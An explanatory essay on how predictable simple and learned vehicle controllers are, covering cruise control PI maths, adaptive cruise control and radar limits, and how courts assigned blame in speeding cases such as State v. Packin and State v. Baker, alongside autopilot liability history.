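# Predicting simple and learned control systems, and who is to blame when they cause harm

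## What it takes to foresee a machine's behaviour, and why blame depends on it

Cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver chooses. A driver who sets it to 100 km/h on a motorway can predict that the throttle will open on a hill, close a little at the top, and stay where it is if a lorry pulls in ahead. She brakes for the lorry herself because she knows the cruise control will not. A driver using a system trained on data often finds it harder to predict what the car will do. He may have driven with it for months and still not know whether it will slow for a cyclist towing a trailer, and the engineers who trained it may not know either.

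The difference matters when somebody gets hurt, because people ordinarily blame one another for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Some philosophers hold that when a learned machine does something its user neither wanted nor expected, it may not be fair to blame anyone, including the user who switched it on and the maker who built it. They call this a responsibility gap. Whether they are right depends largely on what counts as foreseeing a machine's behaviour, which is less obvious than the cruise control example suggests.

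### Written rules and learned weights

A controller is the part of a system that turns measurements into actions, such as speed into throttle. A rule-based controller follows rules that people wrote down. A thermostat, for example, might switch the boiler on below 19 degrees, switch it off above 21, and leave it as it is in between. Anyone who reads these rules can work out what the boiler will do at any temperature. If the house stays cold, there are only a few places to look for the fault.

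A learned controller has no such rules to read. To build one that steers a car, a company might record people driving for thousands of hours and store each camera image with the angle at which the driver held the wheel. Its engineers then take a neural network, which is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. They feed in an image and compare the network's angle with the driver's. A training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this for image after image until the two angles mostly agree. Other learned controllers are trained with rewards instead of recordings, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Engineers call the result of either method a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions. Nobody wrote a rule telling the car to keep clear of a parked van. If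 it does keep clear, the weights together have produced the right angle for images of that sort. An engineer could print out every weight and still not know what the car will do at a junction unlike any in the recordings.

### The same output every time, and still a surprise

A system can be unpredictable in this sense without being random, because predictability depends on whether someone can name the output beforehand. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, and a trained steering policy is normally deterministic, so it gives the same angle whenever it receives the same image.

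Turing (1950) demonstrated that even a small program can be hard to predict. His program on the Manchester computer used only 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the answer to an untried number. Turing thought people find this odd because they assume that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. In practice somebody has to work the consequences out, and Turing admitted that he did this hastily and carelessly and that machines often surprised him.

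Whether a system counts as deterministic can depend on how much of its input the observer sees. A user of a large language model can set its "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the likeliest next token (a word or piece of a word), and still get different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process many people's requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the chips add up numbers, and the order matters because computers round. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Such small differences can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts differ from that point on. The server is deterministic given the full set of requests, but each user sees only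 her own. The tianpan.co blog post *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that in Thinking Machines' test, a thousand identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts, and that all thousand matched once the engineers had fixed the order of the additions. This made the answer repeatable but did not help a user predict it before asking.

Simplicity also does not guarantee that people can predict a machine. They need a good mental model, meaning their own idea of how the system works and what it will do. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms, let them practise with feedback, and then asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People scored 85% on algorithms that met three conditions: the underlying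 idea comes readily to mind, it forms a single coherent idea, and the algorithm applies it much as a person would. They scored 54% on the rest, where guessing would score 50%. One algorithm that met all three conditions ranked posts by a language model's score for writing quality, and people predicted it well although nobody could follow the computation behind it. They did little better than chance on an algorithm that simply counted first-person pronouns, because people do not look for pronouns in a political post. Participants were not told the rules, and the pronoun rule would have been easy to apply if they had been. The result is relevant to people who learn what a machine does by watching it, as drivers often do.

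People's sense of how well they can predict a system is an uncertain guide to how well they do predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), 200 people tried to predict how a program would label the sentiment of texts. Adding explanations to its outputs changed how predictable people felt it was, but not how often they predicted it correctly. Adding randomness made their predictions worse without making them feel less able to predict. Their feeling was still somewhat informative about their accuracy, so a driver's statement that "I knew what it would do" is evidence, but not very strong evidence, that the driver could predict the system.

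### Foreseeing an action, its kind and its frequency

Suppose a car with learned controls sometimes brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge. A driver who foresees the specific action knows the car is about to brake at this bridge. A driver who foresees only the kind of action knows the car sometimes does this, but not when. Someone with good records might also know the frequency, say one bridge in 10,000. That figure is of little use to a person approaching one bridge, but a company with a million cars, each passing one bridge a day, can use it to predict about a hundred sudden stops daily.

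Frequencies can still guide decisions about individual cases. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) poses the forecasting problem of estimating, from a single run of an AI model, how consistent its answer would be over repeated runs. An operator with that estimate could send the cases where the answer is likely to vary to a human.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out mathematically how far an observer can predict a system just by watching it, if the system chooses whatever is best according to some internal model of the world. They call a system strongly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out every decision but one, and weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

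Often an observer cannot get even that. In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and the records show that A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at an improved level. Only two in five of the recorded patients had that level on their own, and the records don't show what would have happened to the other three with the drug. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the world that fit the records exactly. In one, B works for 80% of the patients on the second drug and A for 20%; in the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%. An AI using the first model would choose B and an AI using the second would choose A, but nothing in the AI's past behaviour shows which model it has. The records establish only that B's advantage for these patients is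 between minus 40 and plus 80 percentage points. A user who has seen a car drive itself uneventfully for months is in much the same position when the road changes.

A maker is better placed than that user, since it can test the system in the new setting before selling it. It also has the training data and, often, reports from every car it has sold, so it is the party most likely to know how the system fails and how often. But Scherer (2016) argues in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* that to foresee what a learning machine will do, a person must know what that particular machine has learned, and no designer can know what it will encounter after it leaves the factory. He imagines a weapon that has encountered snipers in houses of a certain look in the Caucasus. In Sana'a it fires on a similar house and kills ten civilians, where soldiers familiar with the street would have known that the sun's glare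 made the house an unlikely sniper's nest. The argument is strong for machines that keep learning in use. If the maker instead freezes the weights and changes them only through updates, it can test the same version that customers will run, so its ignorance depends partly on how much testing it chose to do.

A court knows the most about an accident, but only after it has happened. It may have the logs, the wreckage and an expert's reconstruction, and with that evidence almost any accident looks like one that somebody should have expected. The judge has to set this hindsight aside and ask what the user or the maker could have known beforehand.

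### Control and knowledge

The idea that blame requires foresight is old. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle excuses what people do by force or because of ignorance. An act is forced if its cause lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off. Ignorance excuses if it concerns the particular circumstances, as when a man means only to show how a catapult works and lets it go off. Not knowing the general rules of right and wrong is no excuse. These two excuses imply two conditions of responsibility, control and knowledge. Yi (2024) quotes a line from Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics* that treats control as a power to refrain, describing a voluntary act as one that it was "up to oneself not to do". Once a machine is running, that power is the ability to stop it in time.

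The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses an example to examine how much a person must know to be blamed for harm. John presses a button on a wall, which starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. If he knew it started the treadmill, philosophers disagree about what else he must have had in mind to be blameworthy. Some say he must have believed that this kind of harm, a broken arm, might follow. Others say it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. The disagreement matters for learned controllers because their users can often foresee that somebody might get hurt but can rarely foresee the exact kind of harm.

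John's excuse also fails, on most views, if his ignorance was his own fault because he threw away the instruction booklet or ignored a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman raises a problem for this view. If John did not realise he was doing wrong when he threw away the booklet, his critics need an earlier lapse to blame him for, and then perhaps one before that, so people are to blame much less often than most of us suppose. One reply is that John can be to blame without having been aware that he was doing wrong, because it is enough that he could have read the sign.

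### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. A defendant who never considered the danger may still be liable, because the test of foreseeability is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated harm of that kind. A driver who dozes while the car steers itself cannot defend himself by saying he did not know exactly what it would hit. American courts, as Scherer explains, came to hold that a person who could not have foreseen an injury was not its legal cause and so was not liable for it, though many states now ask instead whether the conduct created or increased the risk.

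Strict liability does not depend on fault or intention. In English and American law, the keeper of a tiger pays for what it does after it escapes, however good the cage. Many countries also make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product without proof of carelessness, although the injured person still has to prove the defect. Some offences are strict too, and courts have convicted drivers of speeding even though cruise control was holding the speed. Foresight matters much less to who pays under such rules, though it may matter just as much to who deserves the blame.

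### The driving levels

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers, sets out the standard vocabulary for who is supposed to do what in a car. It defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
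| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises and intervenes |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, within set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request or after an evident failure |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives and handles its own failures, within set conditions | Rides as a passenger |
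| 5 | Full driving automation | Does the same wherever a human could drive | Rides as a passenger |

Ordinary cruise control is Level 0, because it does not respond to anything outside the car. Adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the car in front, is Level 1. At Level 2, the driver must supervise the driving system and remains responsible. According to SAE International, the roles come from the system's design and not from how people behave, so a driver who stops paying attention while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

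SAE International describes its levels of driving automation as technical rather than legal. They record how the work divides between person and car, whatever sort of controller the engineers built. In Mind Matters' *Who assumes moral responsibility for self-driving cars?*, Jonathan Bartlett comes close to assigning blame directly from the levels. He argues that at Levels 1 and 2 the system is a tool and the driver is responsible for it, while at Level 4 responsibility passes to the manufacturer. He makes an exception for a tool that acts in a way its user could not anticipate, such as a well-kept table saw whose blade flies off and injures a bystander. He also thinks that a car at the lower levels does too little to surprise its driver often, which is doubtful because a Level 2 car may steer by a learned policy that its driver cannot predict. The driver of such a car still has the whole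 duty of watching and correcting it.

Four questions therefore need separate answers whenever a controller does harm:

1. Who could have foreseen the action?
2. In what detail: the action itself, its kind, or only how often such things happen?
3. Who could still have intervened?
4. Whom did people in fact blame?

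## Cruise control and the drivers convicted of speeding with it on

Ordinary cruise control is a good first case because an engineer can write its whole rule on one line. Chrysler began selling it in 1958 and called it "Auto-Pilot" in a brochure that year, quoted by Brookings, a research institute in Washington. *Popular Science* magazine found the idea "faintly ominous", though its reviewer decided that the device helped on long trips. Within twenty years, two American drivers had argued in appeal courts that their cruise control, not they, had broken the speed limit. Both lost, although in each case the device had done something the driver did not expect. The judges' reasons differed from the common explanation, which is that cruise control is so predictable that its driver has no excuse.

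### The loop and its rule

A cruise control measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, moves the throttle to reduce the difference, and measures again. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the effect of each adjustment shows up in the next measurement. Ball (1967), in *Approaches and Trends in Automatic Speed Controls*, listed the parts of a cruise control: the driver's controls, a speed sensor, a "brain", a power unit and the "disengagers" that switch it off.

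The simple rule that Caltech's *Cruise control* gives for the "brain" has two terms:

force = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error

The force is the engine's push on the car. The error is the set speed minus the actual speed, so it is positive when the car is too slow. The accumulated error is the running total of the error over time, which grows while the car is too slow and shrinks while it is too fast. Kp and Ki are fixed numbers, called gains, that an engineer chooses in advance. The two terms are called proportional and integral, and the rule is called PI control. PI control is very common. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used this family of rules.

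Suppose a 1,500 kg car is holding 100 km/h on a level road when it starts up a 4% slope, which rises 4 metres in every 100. Gravity now pulls it back with about 1,500 × 9.81 × 0.04 = 589 newtons (N), on top of the air drag and friction the engine was already overcoming. A controller with Kp = 600 and no integral term adds 600 N for each metre per second of error to the engine force that held the car at 100 km/h on the flat.

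At the foot of the hill the error is zero, so the controller adds nothing, and the car begins to lose about 0.4 m/s every second. After one second it is about 0.3 m/s too slow and the controller is adding some 190 N. The car goes on slowing, but more gently, until the added force equals the pull of the hill. That happens when

error = 589 ÷ 600 ≈ 0.98 m/s

The car therefore settles at about 96.5 km/h and stays there until the hill ends. (Drag falls a little at the lower speed, so the true loss is slightly smaller.) The car cannot return to 100 km/h, because the error would then be zero, the extra force would disappear and the hill would slow the car again. A larger Kp reduces the shortfall without removing it, and in Åström and Murray's example system, too large a Kp makes the output swing back and forth.

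The integral term removes the shortfall. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so the accumulated error is how far the car has fallen behind where it would have been at a steady 100 km/h. If Ki is 40, the controller adds 40 N for every metre the car is behind. While the car is slow it keeps falling further behind, so the force grows until the car is doing 100 km/h again. By then the car is 589 ÷ 40, or about 15 metres, behind, and the integral term supplies the whole 589 N. With these gains the speed would dip by about 0.8 m/s some six seconds into the hill and return to within 0.1 m/s of the setting in a little over half a minute. Gains of this size are realistic for a teaching model, and a cruise control tutorial from the University of Western Ontario ends up with Kp = 800 and Ki = 40.

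Åström and Murray prove this in general. Suppose the speed and the force have both settled but some error remains. The accumulated error would still be growing, so the force would be growing too, which contradicts its having settled. The remaining error must therefore be zero. The proof assumes only that the car settles at some speed, so it holds for any weight of car and any steepness of hill. In Caltech's simulations, the car's mass varies by a factor of three, as it might with passengers or a trailer, and the car still reaches a newly set speed in about five seconds.

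### What the driver has to know

A driver can predict cruise control without understanding how it works. She needs to know what speed she set and that touching the brake disengages the system. She does not need to know the gains, the gradient or the weight of her luggage, because the integral term compensates for all of them. "It holds the speed I set" is a crude mental model, but it describes almost everything the loop achieves. It also meets the conditions under which Popowski and colleagues found that people predict an algorithm well. Drivers need to know more to predict adaptive cruise control, which also reacts to the car in front.

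Her prediction fails when the car cannot produce the force the rule requires. A cruise control that works only the throttle cannot apply the brakes. On an 8% descent, gravity pulls the same car forward with nearly 1,200 N. With the throttle closed, only drag, friction and engine resistance hold the car back, and if they total less than that, it goes faster than the set speed until she brakes.

A very steep climb can make cruise control overshoot its set speed. Åström and Murray simulate a car on a slope so steep that the throttle opens fully and the engine can barely overcome gravity. The car slows at first and then regains speed very gradually. The integral term keeps growing all this time, although the throttle can't open any further. The car returns to its set speed after about 20 seconds, but by then the accumulated error is so large that the throttle stays wide open. The car overshoots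 and needs about another 15 seconds to settle. Engineers call this windup and prevent it by holding the integral term down whenever the throttle reaches its limit. A driver can't tell from the dashboard whether her car has this protection.

Slippery roads are more dangerous because the rule contains no term for grip. If the car loses speed in a skid, the error grows and the controller increases the force when the driver wants less. The encyclopedia article *Cruise control* warns that a car that skids with the system on will keep accelerating.

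An engineer could work out all of these surprises from the rule, and a driver could learn them, but a car with a broken mechanism no longer follows the rule. In 2018 Fiat Chrysler recalled more than 4.8 million vehicles over such a fault, after only one known incident (The Truth About Cars, *4,846,885 Vehicles*, 2018). A short circuit could prevent both the brake pedal and the off switch from cancelling the cruise control, while the car held its speed or accelerated. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, urged owners to stop using cruise control until they had the repair (*Consumer Advisory*). In its recall letter, NHTSA told owners to brake firmly and steadily and shift into neutral if the fault appeared on the road. The brakes may still be strong enough to stop the car even if pressing the pedal doesn't cancel the cruise control.

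A driver whose cruise control will not turn off may not think of another way to stop in time. On 2 July 2026, a man named Wang was driving on a motorway in Jiangsu, China, when his aftermarket cruise control locked at 120 km/h, and neither the brake nor the buttons would turn it off. The local news outlet 紫牛新闻 reported in *生死17分钟* (2026) ("17 minutes between life and death") that police closed the entrances ahead of him and told him by telephone to hold down the electronic parking brake. This stopped the car shortly before the motorway ended.

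Investigators often cannot confirm drivers' claims that their cars would not slow down. Pplware's *Quando o cruise control parecia impossível de desligar* describes drivers who told police this in 2004, 2011 and 2024, two of whom explicitly blamed a stuck cruise control. The 2004 driver covered about 150 km of French motorway at close to 200 km/h, and the technical investigation of his Renault found no fault.

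### Packin and Baker

Milton Packin had his cruise control repaired in New Jersey and then set its dial to 50 mph, the speed limit. He did not look at the speedometer after that. He said the car "took off", and that when he noticed how fast it was going he stopped, or was stopping when a state trooper flagged him down. Police radar measured his speed at 69 mph. He appealed his speeding conviction, arguing that he had not been driving because the cruise control was operating the car. He also argued that if he had been driving, the dial setting proved he meant to keep to the limit.

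In *State v. Packin* (1969), the Superior Court of New Jersey rejected both arguments. The judges held that a motorist who entrusts his car to an automatic device is still "driving" it, and is "no less responsible for its operation" if the device fails to do what the law requires of him. They reasoned that public safety would suffer if drivers could avoid their duties under the traffic laws by handing them to a machine. The prosecution did not have to prove that Packin intended to speed, so his good intentions were no defense. The judges added that he "had but to touch the brake" to switch the device off and slow down.

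Police in Kansas caught Keith Baker driving 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. At his trial he offered evidence that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position, that hitting the off button and the coast button and tapping the brakes had not worked immediately, and that he later had the device repaired. The trial judge refused to hear the evidence, convicted him and fined him $10 and costs.

On appeal Baker conceded that speeding in Kansas was an offence of absolute liability, so his state of mind was irrelevant. He argued that the prosecution still had to show a voluntary act, and that a car accelerating against its driver's efforts was not his act. His argument comes close to Aristotle's excuse of force, which requires that the person contribute nothing.

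The Court of Appeals of Kansas, in *State v. Baker* (1977), agreed with much of this. The judges had "no doubt" that a driver would have a valid defence if his speeding resulted from an unforeseen event that he did not cause and could not prevent, but they denied that Baker's evidence described such an event. Baker had switched on the cruise control himself, he "had or should have had absolute control" over it, and he had evidently managed to stop when the police told him to. In Aristotle's terms, he had contributed something to the speeding. The judges thought that the trial court might well have heard his evidence as an explanation that made the offence less serious, but that it could not have changed the verdict.

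The finding that Baker could control the car is the weakest part of the decision. The court inferred it because he eventually stopped, but he had not been allowed to present his account of what happened before that. NHTSA's advice to Chrysler owners suggests that pressing the pedal hard might have worked where tapping it did not, but nobody had examined this at trial.

### Failed brakes and a broken spring

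Both courts had to explain why other drivers with faulty cars had escaped conviction. One of those drivers, Kremer, went through a flashing red light in Minneapolis because his brakes failed. He had had no trouble with them before and knew of no defect. The trial judge convicted him because the ordinance did not mention knowledge or intent, but the Supreme Court of Minnesota reversed the conviction in *State v. Kremer* (1962). A driver who runs a red light because he fails to see it may be guilty without meaning to break the law, because he does mean to drive forward, whereas Kremer had meant to stop. The judges also noted that legislatures create offences that need no guilty intent because the accused can usually prevent the violation by taking the care that society may reasonably expect. That reasoning does not apply to a careful driver whose brakes fail without warning.

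Weller's case was closer to those of Packin and Baker, because his throttle also would not close. He was driving his Rambler through a 45 mph zone in Meriden, Connecticut, and had slowed behind a turning car. He accelerated to 35 or 40 mph and lifted his foot, but the pedal stayed down. He pulled it up, but the car kept gaining speed. It entered a police radar zone at 72 mph and left it at 80. Weller then shifted into neutral and pulled over before any officer signalled to him. A mechanic found that the spring that closes the throttle plate had broken. If the spring breaks when the plate is at least halfway open, the plate swings fully open and the driver can no longer control it with the pedal.

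The Connecticut Appellate Court found Weller not guilty in *State v. Weller* (1967). Judges may normally infer that a speeding driver meant to go at that speed, but the driver can rebut the inference, and Weller had done so.

Greene, a bus driver in Ohio, drove whichever bus his employer gave him that day. His brakes worked properly until they failed at a stop sign. An intermediate court excused him because he had no warning and was not responsible for maintaining the bus. The Ohio Supreme Court restored his conviction in a few lines in *City of Kettering v. Greene* (1966), holding that brake failure was no excuse. It had explained more fully a year earlier, in *Stump v. Phillians* (1965), that ordinary care is not enough because a driver controls the brakes and their maintenance. That fairly describes a man who owns his car, but not Greene, who neither chose the bus nor maintained it. Danker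 (1967), in *Brake Failure as Negligence Per Se*, observed that American courts had yet to agree on a rule for brakes that fail without the driver's knowledge.

| Driver | What failed | Warning beforehand | Means of slowing down | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packin, New Jersey | Cruise control | Repair that morning | Brake | Guilty |
| Baker, Kansas | Cruise control | None mentioned | Brake, though tapping it did not work at once | Guilty |
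| Kremer, Minnesota | Brakes | None | None mentioned | Conviction reversed |
| Weller, Connecticut | Throttle spring | None | Neutral gear, which he used at 80 mph | Not guilty |
| Greene, Ohio | Bus brakes | None | None mentioned | Guilty |

### Was it because cruise control is predictable?

Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes, you could still be the one who gets sued* calls Packin's case straightforward. He could turn on the cruise control and set its speed, so it made sense to hold him responsible for what it did, whereas the driver of a more complex car shares control with its software. Many people would add that Packin knew what to expect, since cruise control holds the speed the driver sets, and that he could hardly complain about a speed he had chosen.

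Packin set the device to 50, but the car went 69. Setting the dial did not let him control the speed, and his mental model, which was correct for a working device, led him to predict the wrong speed. Baker presumably did not expect his control to stick either. At most, Packin might have foreseen this kind of failure, since the device had needed a repair that same morning. The judges mentioned the repair only when summarising his testimony and drew no conclusion from it. If foresight had decided these cases, Packin and Weller would probably have had the same outcome, because a throttle fault surprised them both.

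The judges relied instead on the rule that speeding requires no intent, and on the facts that each driver had chosen to hand part of the driving to a device and could still brake. Douma and Palodichuk (2012), in *Criminal Liability Issues Created by Autonomous Vehicles*, put speeding in a class of offences for which the standard is "either you did it or you didn't".

The Court of Appeals of Kansas used the first fact, delegation, to distinguish Baker from Kremer and Weller. The judges reasoned that brakes and a throttle are essential to a car, while cruise control is a device to which the driver "has voluntarily delegated partial control". This reasoning has some merit, because Baker could have driven home without cruise control, and a person who takes on an extra risk for comfort has a weaker claim to be excused when something goes wrong.

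The distinction is less firm than it looks, though. Weller also relied on a mechanism, since he trusted a spring to close the throttle when he lifted his foot. He did not think of this as delegation because every car has such a spring. By that measure, a driver's responsibility for a device would decline as the device became standard, which seems odd. The argument is also harder to apply to devices that make driving safer. A driver who turns on a system that prevents more crashes than it causes has delegated a task, but it is hard to say he has taken an extra risk.

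The driver's power to brake is a better reason, and the Superior Court of New Jersey used it to distinguish Kremer, who had no opportunity to correct the fault. But it does not explain all five outcomes. Weller shifted into neutral at 80 mph when he could have done so at 50, and nobody on the appeal court asked whether he should have thought of it sooner. Baker tried three controls and was convicted. Part of the difference comes from state law, not the machinery. Minnesota and Connecticut required that the driver intend the forbidden act, though not that he intend to break the law. Ohio would not excuse even brake failure. Kansas had a statute on absolute liability, and its judges remarked that Connecticut apparently had none.

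Packin needed some foresight to brake in time, but he only had to know that a car's speed can drift from what its driver wants. He did not have to predict that his cruise control would run away, because a glance at the speedometer now and then would have shown him the problem in time to brake. So the simplicity of cruise control does count against its driver, because it makes mistakes easy to notice and correct, including ones he did not expect. This reasoning applies only partly to a car that also steers. Its driver may be able to brake just as easily, but he has to watch far more than his speed, and a steering error may leave him a second or less to react.

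The defence that the Kansas judges described has the same structure. It requires an event that the driver did not foresee, did not cause and could not prevent, so surprise is necessary but does not excuse anyone by itself. Whether a driver can use the defence depends on what counts as causing the event. The judges said that Baker, by activating the cruise control, was "the agent in causing the act of speeding". If switching on cruise control always counts as causing the speeding, the defence is closed to every driver who uses it, even one who brakes hard and shifts into neutral without effect. If it only sometimes counts, a driver in Wang's position might have a defence in Kansas, although Wang's add-on device would complicate it. The court did not have to decide this, because it believed that Baker could have stopped.

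Douma and Palodichuk imagine a car with a button for taking a drunk owner home. Courts have interpreted "control" of a vehicle so broadly that a drunk person asleep in the passenger seat of a parked car, with the keys in a pocket, may count as controlling it. A drunk occupant who can override the self-driving car therefore risks a conviction for drunk driving. Douma and Palodichuk suggest that the car disable the override when its occupant is drunk. The awkward result is that the occupant would be safer from prosecution because he had less power to prevent an accident.

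Police still rely on the delegation argument. In August 2026, officers in Parker, Colorado, publicised the stop of a driver who denied responsibility for his speed (Blyn, 2026, *Police issue warning after man in self-driving car says he wasn't responsible*). SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* reported that he had been doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone with Tesla's driving system on. The police replied that such technology does not replace the driver.

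### The longer history of autopilots

Packin and Baker come late in the history that Elish and Hwang (2015) tell in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, which begins with aircraft. Lawrence Sperry's automatic pilot first flew successfully in New York in 1913, and within a few years a newspaper claimed in a headline that a similar device made airships "foolproof". In 1947 an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic controlled by punched cards while most of its crew played cards and read books. Responsibility for accidents mostly stayed with the pilots and the airlines, although, as Elish and Hwang observe, anyone who believed the press would have expected it to move from pilots to the designers of these systems.

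In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not switching on an autopilot that would have corrected for it. Delegating control can therefore be careful, which the reasoning in Baker's case does not allow for. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiffs argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot with an unguarded switch. The manufacturer, Bendix, had warned of this risk in its manual, and the judge treated the warning as a kind of guard.

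In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), as in Packin's case, somebody had replaced part of the equipment the day before. The autopilot malfunctioned and threw the aircraft into a sudden manoeuvre, which injured a passenger. A jury found that the airline had taken due care, but the appeal court reversed, holding that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. The Kansas judges later described a similar defence in Baker's case, which was a traffic prosecution rather than a suit by an injured passenger.

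American aviation rules combine the same two ideas that the judges applied to Packin. One rule requires that pilots be able to disengage an autopilot quickly or overpower it, and another makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft. Official certification guidance assumes that a pilot who notices a malfunction will take up to three seconds to begin correcting it in cruising flight, and one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang know of no study that supports either figure. Cars have a rougher equivalent of the first rule, a federal standard under which the throttle must return to idle when the driver lets go of the accelerator.

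Official investigators also attributed most accidents involving American airliners between 1978 and 1990 to the crew, while cockpits were becoming steadily more automated and flying was becoming safer. When Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard, news reports led with the pilots' errors. They mentioned further down that ice had blocked the speed sensors, that the autopilot had then disconnected, and that the sensors were known to ice up but nobody had yet fixed the problem. Elish and Hwang call the operator in such cases a "liability sponge", who absorbs liability for actions that many people and machines contributed to.

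Overall, they find a "counter-intuitive focus on human responsibility" while machines do more and more of the work. The evidence for this is strong in aviation regulation and accident reports but, as they acknowledge, more mixed in the lawsuits. The airline lost its appeal in *Nelson*. In another case, the aircraft maker Piper had to pay after the plaintiffs produced enough evidence that an autopilot had malfunctioned as the pilot disengaged it, though such evidence rarely survives a crash.

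For cruise control, Elish and Hwang rely on the speeding convictions of Packin and Baker. They describe Baker as arguing that he did not intend to speed, but he had conceded the issue of intent. Two traffic offences cannot show much about how the law divides blame between drivers and makers, because a traffic court judges only the driver. Civil courts can also consider the maker's responsibility. Elish and Hwang themselves note a large exception in Toyota, which denied that it had designed its cars negligently but offered settlements to victims and owners over unintended acceleration. A jury has since divided the blame for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, between a driver and a maker.

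Elish and Hwang expected liability for driverless cars to fall on whoever was overseeing the vehicle, as it had on pilots. They thought this would be unfair to ordinary buyers, who lack a pilot's training and cannot judge the risk, while the manufacturer has the data and can change the design. A driverless car might also work exactly as designed and still surprise its owner, and under existing law the maker would not have to pay because the car would have no defect. They proposed strict liability for makers in such cases, unless the maker had explained to the user how the system makes decisions and when to intervene. Baker would not have needed this rule to sue a manufacturer, because a cruise control that sticks on "accelerate" is defective in the ordinary sense, but the defect gave him no defence to a speeding charge.

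## Adaptive cruise control and what drivers think it will do

Elish and Hwang would spare a maker strict liability if it explained its system to the user. Makers of adaptive cruise control (ACC) have long printed such explanations in owner's manuals. ACC mostly follows written rules, and a driver who knew them could predict much of what it does. She could also predict the danger that it won't brake for a car that is already standing still, as many versions do not. In surveys, a large share of owners expect them to brake.

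### Holding a gap

ACC adds a sensor to ordinary cruise control, usually a radar at the front of the car and sometimes a camera or a laser. The radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes from objects ahead. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object, and the shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast that distance is changing.

The system then has to choose a vehicle to follow. ISO (2018), the third edition of the international standard for ACC, requires the system to do this itself when there are several vehicles ahead. On a straight road, it should pick the vehicle ahead in its own lane. On a bend, a lorry in the next lane may be straight ahead of the radar, and the system sometimes follows it by mistake.

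Most systems keep a gap that grows with speed:

wanted gap = standstill distance + time gap × speed

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a standstill distance of 5 m and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the wanted gap is 5 + 1.5 × 30 = 50 m. The driver can usually choose the time gap, from settings between about 0.8 and 2.2 seconds, according to Tordeux, Lebacque and Lassarre (2019), in *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems*. They compare several formulas for turning the gap into an acceleration. A common one, slightly rearranged, is

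acceleration = (gap − wanted gap) ÷ (T × R) + (speed of the car ahead − own speed) ÷ T

T is the time gap. R is a fixed number of seconds that determines how gently the system corrects the gap. Suppose R is 5 and a car doing 28 m/s pulls in 40 m ahead. The gap is 10 m too short, so the first term is −10 ÷ 7.5, or −1.33. The second is −2 ÷ 1.5, also −1.33. The driver's car therefore brakes at about 2.7 m/s² and eventually settles at 28 m/s, 47 m behind the other car. If the other car leaves the lane, the system returns to the speed the driver set.

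### Why a stopped car is different

When a car travels at 30 m/s, a parked van, a road sign, a bridge and a metal drain cover ahead all approach it at 30 m/s. Many automotive radars measure height too poorly to distinguish a sign above the lane from a vehicle in it. A system that braked for every such echo would brake hard for bridges on an open motorway, with traffic close behind. Engineers have therefore often programmed the software to ignore echoes from objects that are not moving along the road. A car that slows to a stop while the radar is tracking it is easier to handle, because the system has already identified it as a vehicle.

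*Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) calls this a "notorious radar issue" that many manuals mention. The 2018 edition of the international standard does not require ACC to respond to stationary objects, or to slow ones, meaning anything moving at less than 1 m/s or a tenth of the car's own speed, whichever is greater. For a car travelling at 30 m/s, that includes a tractor doing 10 km/h. If a system is designed not to respond to stationary objects, the maker must tell the driver, but a statement in the owner's manual is enough. The first edition (ISO, 2002) already had this rule for stationary objects. The draft of the fourth edition, which was open for comment until August 2026 according to DIN's *ISO/DIS 15622* (2026), still does not require a response.

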